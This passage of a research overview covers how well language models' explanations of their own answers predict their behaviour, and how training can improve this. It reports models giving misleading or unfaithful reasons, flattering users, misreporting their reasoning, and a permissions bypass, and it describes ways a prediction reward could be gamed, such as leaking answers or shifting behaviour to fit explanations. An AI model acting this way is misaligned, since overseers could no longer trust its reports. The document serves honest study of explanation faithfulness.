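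Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) measures the addition. It is the share of the possible improvement in a simulator's accuracy that an explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a simulator is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, it has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The same 6-point gain from 50% would give an NSG of 0.12. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative NSG means they made it worse. The measure is unreliable when simulators are almost always right without explanations. A rise from 98% to 99% gives an NSG of 0.50, but on a 100-question test that is one more correct prediction.

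### Eighteen models and 7,000 changed questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues introduced NSG because an older test had stopped working on the strongest models. That test, like Eftekharizadeh's experiment, planted a misleading hint and checked whether the explanation mentioned the hint's influence. Newer models often ignore such hints, which leaves no influence to mention, and Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NSG does not need to mislead the model, because even a strong model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

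The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Some questions were medical, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Others were about whether an employee would leave, how much a person earned, or whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. Five models served as simulators.

All 18 models had a positive NSG overall, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, whose explanations raised prediction accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among commercial models. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%.

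The NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car. On the car questions, explanations from several small models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. On written questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested scored only 9.4% and 2.9%.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so no explanation could make them perfectly predictable. But this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score. A simulator that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations.

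*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading it. This was true of 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 15.1% of Qwen 3 0.6B's. The definition covers only predictions made with the explanation, so the simulators may have got some of these cases wrong without it too.

One highly misleading explanation concerned a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, that principle still implied going straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved, choosing to kill the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

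The researchers found little sign that models generally hide the influence of race or sex. In the income questions, changes to race or sex were no more likely than other changes to come with a highly misleading explanation, while changes to education and occupation were more likely to. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation, although changing them changed its answer.

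### Explanations from other models

The researchers tested whether any sensible explanation would help a simulator, regardless of its source, by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with an outside model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
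| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger, but the outside explanations provided around nine-tenths as much benefit.

### Human simulators

All the simulators in that study were AI models. Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning about facts. The dataset's best-known example is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw a question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. Then they read the robot's explanation and predicted again.

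The explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and the researchers acknowledge that their study was too small to measure such effects well. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the question a second time. Still, they felt they understood the robot much better, even though their predictions improved only slightly, if at all.

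Their notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that covered the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Sometimes a detail led people to a wrong prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous.

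AI simulators gained much more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may come from the simulators being more willing to guess, since they could decline to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the AI simulator's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A high NSG with AI simulators is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a human reader.

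### Different kinds of explanation

Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others came from a program that removes or changes parts of the passage to find which parts affect the answer.

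| What the simulator read | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent rewriting of the influential evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

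Fluency raised the simulator's score very little, because the score depends on what the simulator can work out from the text. This is reassuring, since padding and irrelevant brain science raised people's ratings in other experiments.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' short explanations, about 135 words on average, helped simulators more than their step-by-step reasoning, which averaged 722 words. Reasoning helped more elsewhere, and the tasks may account for the difference. A short explanation of why an employee will leave can name the facts that would also decide a similar case, but one about a single answer on a passage may have no bearing on the next question, which longer reasoning is more likely to touch on.

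Much of the benefit of a model's reasoning carried over to predicting other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models. The simulator seems to have learned mostly about the passage and less about Llama 3.

### CHIVE: explaining odd behaviour in real conversations

These studies all used questions from standard datasets, but Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find and explain strange behaviour in more natural settings. Their example of the misleading parameter names "max" and "min" came from CHIVE.

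CHIVE first runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most from real users' chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. The investigator then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It does this 5 to 15 times, trying to rule out other causes as well as confirm the likely one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

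In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the user's phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

The researchers assume that many of the investigator's explanations are partly wrong, so they test simulators only on the measured results of the edits. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they count a claim as true only if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

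### Reading a model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into simpler features, each with a label. In earlier tests, all three had helped investigators find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model.

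A simulator read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. With Gemma 3 27B as the model under study, the table gives the chance that the simulator rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the simulator used | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
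|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any simulator, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls, improving the instructions, and studying a different model didn't help either.

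The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom stated that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions did so for only 3 of 479 true claims, so the simulator had to guess the connection from pages of loosely related text. For instance, Gemma once looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the simulator concluded that Gemma had picked one and that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the conversation, the simulator had identified the default setting as the source of the name.

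In this setting, the untrained models' explanations of their own odd behaviour did not help any of five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest that explaining a mistake or an odd choice in an open-ended conversation may be a different task from explaining a yes-or-no judgement about a patient or an employee. If so, the positive results from the 18 models may not extend to the cases where people most want an explanation.

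In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the result on tools. Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model has no need to predict the outcome, so the test is only a proxy for cases where rerunning can't settle the question, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Most of the behaviours were also simple, like coding mistakes, whereas a plan to deceive might leave a clearer trace in the activations. And investigators often use the tools to find out what a model represented at the time, which can be worth knowing even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit.

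They still think the failure is a bad sign for harder cases. The claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had not seen this as legitimate. This is a prediction about what the model would do in a changed situation. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence.

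### Choosing the changed questions

The quality of such a test depends on its changed questions, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes three ways to choose them badly.

If researchers change only one thing at a time, they may miss how a model combines facts. For example, low pay might affect the model's output only for employees who have been at a company for years.

Editing one concept at a time can produce incoherent cases. When the researchers applied an earlier method that works this way, it produced a company executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Readers can learn little about how a model treats real patients from its answer about an impossible one.

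The new question can also test different knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A simulator may understand the explanation but still not know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill.

Mayne and Kang's team avoided these problems by drawing both questions in a pair from real records that differed in at most two features. The car questions have no such records, so the team generated scenarios and varied the number of each kind of person. The limit matters because explanations help less when the two questions differ in more features. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell steadily as the researchers raised the limit from one difference to three and then five.

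CHIVE made the opposite choice and kept only edits that changed one thing. Both choices are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Using two real records tests how well a reader can predict the model's answers on cases it is likely to encounter. But if both tenure and education differ between the records, a change in the answer doesn't show which of them mattered. A single edit is a better test of a stated cause because nothing else changes.

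The choice of follow-up question can determine whether explanations seem to help. In Hong and Roth's study with people, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the follow-up question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up. Some follow-ups were so close to the original question that people could repeat the first answer without needing the explanation.

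### Does an explanation that helps have to be faithful?

NSG is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Treating a high score as evidence of faithfulness requires the converse, that an explanation that helps is faithful. The converse doesn't follow from the principle, and it can fail in several ways.

An explanation may name something that is only correlated with the real cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb* from that list, and reasoned that the show had been a big hit. But the show's position in the list mattered most. The model picked it in 30 of 30 responses when the show came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last. If researchers had tested the explanation only on other lists that started with the most famous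 show, "I pick hits" would have predicted every choice. Lists that separate fame from position would reveal the problem, but researchers would need to suspect that position matters before they could design them.

Explanations can also help by correcting a simulator's biases. In the study of 18 models, simulators tended to predict changed answers too often. When the model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a new one in 17 to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12 to 20% with it. A generic sentence such as "small details wouldn't change my mind" might have had some of the same effect without naming any cause, and researchers could test this by giving simulators such a sentence for comparison. Correcting this bias can't easily account for the whole gain, because the two strongest simulators had much less of it and still gained about five points.

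An outside model's explanation can be faithful, because faithfulness depends on whether the explanation gives the real cause of an answer, whoever wrote it. If two models both give great weight to an employee's time at the company, either can correctly explain the other's answer. So a model's explanation of its own answer may still be faithful even though a model that had no part in producing the answer could explain it almost as well.

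The swap therefore tests instead whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the small advantage they found may come from introspection or from facts the models learned about their own habits during training. CHIVE's designers looked for privileged access and found no sign of it.

A harder objection is that two different processes can produce the same answers. According to its own explanation, Anthropic's model added by carrying the 1, but its real method relied partly on a rough estimate. Both methods give the same answers to similar sums, so a simulator using the explanation would predict those answers perfectly, and no test of this kind would reveal that the explanation was false. One reply, in the spirit of Jacovi and Goldberg, is that the explanation is still faithful enough for someone who only wants to know what the model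 will answer. This reply works as long as the two methods agree, but they might differ on very long numbers, where an estimate could go wrong in ways that carrying wouldn't. A reader who trusted the explanation wouldn't expect those errors.

A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. GPT-5.2 once explained that it had chosen between two equally deadly crashes "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but no simulator could use it to predict the next choice more than half the time. Scoring the simulator's probabilities would fix this. Suppose that without the explanation, a simulator would have given a 90% probability that the model would repeat its choice. If the choice is really a coin toss, that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.41. A simulator that relied on the explanation would forecast 50% and improve the score to 0.25, a gain that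 counting correct predictions would miss. The researchers would also have to run the model many times to check that it chooses each option about half the time.

The test is more conclusive when an explanation clearly predicts one choice and the model makes another. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures implied that the car would go straight no matter who was in the road. When the model chose to swerve instead, the principle could not have been the whole reason for its first choice, unless the model was inconsistent, which repeated runs could rule out.

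NSG is an average, though, so it can hide such failures. A model could explain thousands of routine decisions well but misstate its reasons in the few that matter most, and its score would hardly change. Safety teams worry most about models that have an incentive to misreport their reasons, and the 18 models had no obvious incentive to do so when explaining why they thought an employee would quit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether a model that explains itself well without such an incentive would still do so with one.

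## Training an AI on the predictive value of its explanations

A developer can also use a simulator's accuracy as a reward, so that training favors explanations that help the simulator. Unlike approval, this reward depends on what the model does as well as what it writes, so the same explanation can score well for one model and badly for another.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Their method has five steps:

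1. Make pairs of questions. In one set of experiments, the first version contains a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option, and the second version leaves it out.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a simulator the first version with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the model's answer to the second. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
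4. Have the model rewrite any reasoning that failed, stating openly that the hint influenced it. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Then go back to step 2.

In the last step, training lowers

−*R* log *p*(success) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(failure)),

where *p* is the probability that the model writes a given piece of reasoning with its answer. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to keep the second logarithm finite.) The weight *R* depends on a second simulator that sees the answer but not the reasoning. By comparing the two simulators, the researchers can tell whether the reasoning helped, misled or made no difference.

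The rewriting step matters because training needs good examples to reinforce. If 80% of the reasoning passes at first and the model can repair 90% of the rest, 98% of the questions have a good example. The usual alternative is to sample several attempts and reinforce the ones that work. In a comparison on exam questions, sampling took more than ten hours to reach a level that rewriting reached in two. Sampling also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left its length about the same.

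The gains on planted hints were large. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially caught 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training, it caught 87% and wrongly attributed an answer to the hint less than 3% of the time.

In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user says they think she wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not its influence on the answer. It described the act as minor, and the model answered no. After training, the model reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no. The training made the model open about its flattery, which was Hase and Potts's only aim, but did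 not reduce the flattery itself.

Results were much weaker on general questions. For these, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The researchers kept the ones on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points on the sentence questions. Some of that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On two of the other datasets, the improvement came entirely from more predictable answers.

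The method also did little for hints that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the simulator on these with

√(share of real influences caught × (1 − share of false alarms)),

which is zero for a simulator that always blames the hint. The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Both kinds changed the model's answers about equally often, so a lack of influence doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that it reflects language models' known trouble with negation.

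Training on hints carried over to new hints and new datasets. But it didn't help with the general questions, and training on the general questions didn't help with hints. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence and may not have become better at explaining itself in general.

### Self-CTRL: changing the explanation or the behaviour

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, said it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. A developer could resolve the conflict by changing either what the model says about itself or what it does.

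Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a method that can do either. The model describes how it handles a class of inputs and, separately, responds to an input from that class. A consistency score measures how well the description predicts the response. Training then minimises

*L* = *λ* *L*(behaviour) + (1 − *λ*) *L*(explanation),

where both terms fall as consistency rises. If *λ* is 0, training changes only the explanations, and if *λ* is 1, it changes only the behaviour.

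The researchers first tried this on 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads between 10% and 90%. They trained a model to write realistic sequences of flips for all 100, but told it the chance of heads for only 50. For the other 50, the model could produce heads at roughly the right rate but could not state that rate accurately.

They then used Self-CTRL on 40 of those coins. The score was the log probability of the model's own flips if its stated chance of heads were true. Suppose a model writes 70 heads and 30 tails. Stating a 70% chance of heads scores −88 bits, stating 50% scores −100, and stating 90% scores −110. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by stating the rate at which it actually produces heads.

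The researchers used the last ten coins to test whether the skill carried over. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 if every stated chance matches the model's own flips and 0 if the model does no better than stating the average for every coin. *R*² on these coins rose from 0.24 to 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a model that had learned the true chances for the other 90 coins. With only ten coins, that difference means little, but Self-CTRL did about as well without anyone telling the model the answers for the 40 coins.

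The second experiment used rules about refusing requests. Llama described in two or three sentences what it would and wouldn't write in response to, for example, requests for hate speech. No exact formula can determine whether a response follows such a rule, so the researchers used Llama as a jury whose members judged from conflicting moral theories. They expected the jurors to agree more about a precise rule than a vague one.

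To test the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and wrote two new requests, one that Llama should refuse according to the rule and one that it should answer. Before training, the rules made Llama look more cautious than it was. It refused only 36% of the requests it was predicted to refuse, but answered 99% of those it was predicted to answer. After training on explanations alone, it refused 92% of the first group and still answered 99% of the second. Overall, the share of correct predictions rose from about 68% to about 96%.

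On a separate set of 400 borderline requests, the NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. After training on behaviour alone, attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 15%, but the NSG fell to −0.29 and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Training on both gave an NSG of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

Changing a model's behaviour can make it safer while leaving its rules too vague for predicting what it will do. Developers should train the behaviour if they want the model to follow a rule, and the explanation if they want to find out what the model does. Either way, the model has to refuse some of the training requests and answer others. Qwen3-8B rarely refuses anything, so when Pres and colleagues tried it, a vague rule fitted the data as well as a precise one.

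### Training on CHIVE's experiments

The experiments with hints and refusal rules tested influences that researchers had chosen in advance. CHIVE's records of unexpected behaviour in real conversations provide more varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues used them in two ways.

In the first, the model saw one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and predicted, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. One example is whether Gemma would still have misstated the range of the random-number function if the parameters had neutral names. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 such questions from investigations by Claude Opus. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, trained on 40,368 questions from its own investigations of itself, so its improvement couldn't come from copying a stronger model.

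Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including conversations from a different source. They predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which were not used in training. When asked whether removing the hint would change the answer, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes before training, and the larger model almost always answered no. The table shows how often each answered yes after training.

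| Model and type of hint | Hint had mattered | Hint had not mattered | Opus 4.8, hint had mattered | Opus 4.8, hint had not mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 82% | 9% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam question | 83% | 53% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 11% | 0% | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam question | 45% | 1% | 62% | 3% |

The small model beat Opus on users' opinions but raised many false alarms on exam questions, and the large model still missed most of the influences. Even so, the training transferred more widely than in Hase and Potts's work, and the variety of CHIVE's data is a likely reason.

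In the second use, which was closer to what people want from an explanation, the researchers asked a model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to write the investigator's report of causes and supporting experiments. The larger model's accuracy at telling whether a hint had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On questions that included a user's opinion, the smaller model named the opinion as a cause 84% of the time when it had mattered and 82% of the time when it hadn't.

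On new investigations, these explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. The trained models made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and the claims were often wrong. Weak simulators predicted poorly on their own, so believing the claims did little harm. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation and did worse when they trusted the explanations.

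This task is harder because the model has to find the cause among many candidates instead of judging one it is given. The training data were also worse, because the reports were an investigator's interpretation and probably contained errors, whereas an experiment had settled each yes-or-no answer. The training rewarded the model for imitating the reports, not for writing explanations that helped a simulator, so the result doesn't show how well rewarding helpful explanations would work on open questions.

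### When the model changes during training

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. Suppose a model answers A when a hint is present and B when it isn't. A researcher records that removing the hint changes the answer, and trains the model on this explanation. If the training leads the model to answer B with or without the hint, the explanation becomes false. Collecting new data every time the model changes would take a lot of resources.

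Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this may often be unnecessary. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour:

loss = error on the explanations + *λ* × drift.

The behaviour drifted somewhat anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations on exam questions with hints, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, although all its training explanations described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

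The model's explanations also reflected what it learned from other training. In one experiment, Qwen learned to answer nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, with no training on how to explain those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions, and for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A version that had not learned to answer the nonsense questions predicted these effects no better than chance.

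One possible reason is that the model came to use the same internal process for answering and for explaining. To test this, the researchers copied pieces of internal activity from one run of the model into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

The training explanations must still be mostly right. When Guo and colleagues replaced some of them with random errors, the effect appeared if at least 70% matched the model's current behaviour and vanished at 60%. Yet Qwen could learn from explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched its own only 53% of the time. Random errors may do more harm than another model's consistent habits, but the researchers say they can't fully explain when the effect occurs. They also trained and tested each model on a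 single narrow task. When Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty on CHIVE's more varied data, it kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

### From one style of explanation to another

A model that learns to give better explanations in one format may not be able to apply what it learned in another. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested this with simple tasks, such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. For "I hate waking up early", a model could explain its answer by naming "hate" as the most important word, blanking it out, or replacing it with "love". An explanation counted as faithful if making the change flipped the model's answer.

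To create training examples, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and chose the one with the largest influence,

influence = *p*(answer | full text) − *p*(answer | text without the word).

After training on messages, the larger of the two models named a decisive word 25.5% of the time, up from 14.0%. Its rewritten messages flipped the answer 59.5% of the time, up from 30.3%. These figures are low partly because changing one word often can't flip an answer. Even among the training examples for naming a word, only about 30% passed the test.

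Training in one style of explanation also improved the others. A model trained only to name words got better at blanking them out and at writing messages that would reverse its answer, though these outputs look quite different. Transfer to new tasks was weaker, and Doi and colleagues found it reliably only for naming words. However, these models may not have learned anything specific to themselves, since most readers would guess that "hate" matters in a complaint about mornings.

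### The dispute over privileged access

A model trained on its own behaviour may explain that behaviour well because it learned facts that any model could have learned from the same data. *Looking Inward* (2024) introduced the usual test for privileged access. Researchers gather data on how model A behaves, then train both A and another model, B, on that data. If A then predicts A's behaviour in new cases better than B does, A presumably has information that B lacks.

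In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Guo and colleagues compared two more similar models and found a smaller gap. Their trained Qwen explained its own behaviour correctly 88% of the time, while a fresh copy of the original Qwen, trained on that behaviour, was correct 78.5% of the time.

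Other evidence favours privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports it in leading models, though the ability did not transfer easily between models or tasks. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, self-explanations beat explanations from other model families by a few points. Some models might have had this advantage because they had access to their own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, had it too.

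Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for models predicting themselves. They used the same two models as Li and colleagues and gave each 23,944 examples about itself or about the other. Llama predicted the effects of edits on Qwen as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. The researchers also note that *Looking Inward* found an advantage on other tasks but none on hints. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that models could not judge their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, any better than they could judge other models'.

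The choice of models can't explain why Li's and Karvonen's teams disagree. Karvonen's team suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that varied behaviour requires more data. Both models would have to learn the target's general habits before inside information would help.

The length of the behaviour may matter too. When the answer is short, Qwen can work out what it would say without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to guess which mistakes Qwen would make. A model can't so easily work out a long reply before giving a yes-or-no prediction about it, and the models in *Looking Inward* struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. Length could explain the null result on CHIVE's data, but not the null result on hints in *Looking Inward*, which involved GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

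Having similar internals may matter more than being the same model. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. Judged against existing descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own activity, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Qwen scored 70.3, and a Llama model almost nine times as large did no better than the small ones.

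Even a clear advantage would not prove that a model introspects. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model would also have to represent its own states as such, which rehearsing an answer doesn't require. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their internal states. In one type, simple programs that saw only the input could predict the reports as well as the models could. In another, four open models had to detect when researchers had altered their internal activity. They often gave the same report when an unusual prompt had caused the change, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

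### Explaining without privileged access

A different model can also usefully explain a chatbot's answers. After seeing enough of the chatbot's behaviour, it can learn what influences those answers, just as a doctor can explain a rash without having had one.

A developer could therefore train a separate model to explain the original. This training would not change the original model's behaviour, so the explanations would not go out of date in the process. A close relative of the original might be a good choice, given the results with Llama-3-8B. Self-explanation would still be convenient for users, who can ask the chatbot directly, and it may need less data. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at describing its own internal patterns, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores.

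Privileged access matters more when nobody can run an experiment to settle the question, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. An outside observer might have no good evidence either way. A model with privileged access could provide some, but a model without it would be guessing from the same evidence as the observer.

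## How a reward for prediction can be gamed

Flattery and padding do little to raise a simulator's accuracy, because its predictions have to match what the model does. But training reinforces anything that raises the score, including changes that leave the explanation no better or make it worse. Researchers have seen several of these problems in experiments, while others are so far only a concern.

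### Giving away the answer

In the simplest test, a simulator reads a question and an explanation and predicts the model's answer to that same question. An explanation can pass this test by revealing the answer. For example, one question asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" was one of the options. The explanation said that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, which reveals the answer but gives no reason for it.

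Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They test the simulator with the question alone, with the question and the explanation, and with the explanation alone. If the simulator is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, whatever their sizes:

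LAS = ½ (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations),

where each gain is the rise in the simulator's accuracy when it reads the explanation as well as the question. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, and 80 of them leak.

| Explanations | Number | Correct from the question alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | 30 points |
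| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 90 (90%) | 20 points |

The overall gain of 20 points gives an NSG of 0.67, which looks excellent, but the LAS is only ½ (30 − 20) = 5 points because the explanations that didn't reveal the answer misled the simulator.

Real models showed the same pattern. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 93.7% of its answers, but their LAS was −15.8 points.

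It is hard to give a good reason without hinting at the conclusion, so leakage isn't always a fault. People's explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. High leakage rates also expose a weakness in LAS, because half the score depends on a single explanation when the other 99 in a set of 100 leak.

Hase and colleagues also trained models with a reward that penalises leakage,

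*α* P(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − *α*) P(answer | explanation alone),

where P is the probability the simulator gives to the model's actual answer and *α* sets the balance between the two aims. Training with this reward was unstable. A related method cut one model's leakage from 86% to 75%, but only one of the four changes in LAS that it produced was statistically significant.

Asking the simulator about a changed question avoids most of the problem, because the model writes its explanation before anyone asks that question. But the model may be able to guess the change. If training always deletes a planted hint, the model can learn to state the answer it would have given without one. To make the change harder to guess, researchers can put the hint only in the changed question. When Hase and Potts tried this with six kinds of hint, the model had to guess which kind to discuss,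 and a wrong guess did not help the simulator. Unpredictable changes make leakage harder, but they also make it harder for the model to learn what it should explain.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

In the business-plan example, explanation C ("You said you were proud of it; otherwise I would have called it weak") slightly overstated the effect of the user's remark. Training could correct the explanation, or it could lead the chatbot to call the plan sound whenever the user says they are proud of it and never otherwise. C would then be fully accurate, but the chatbot would flatter users more than before.

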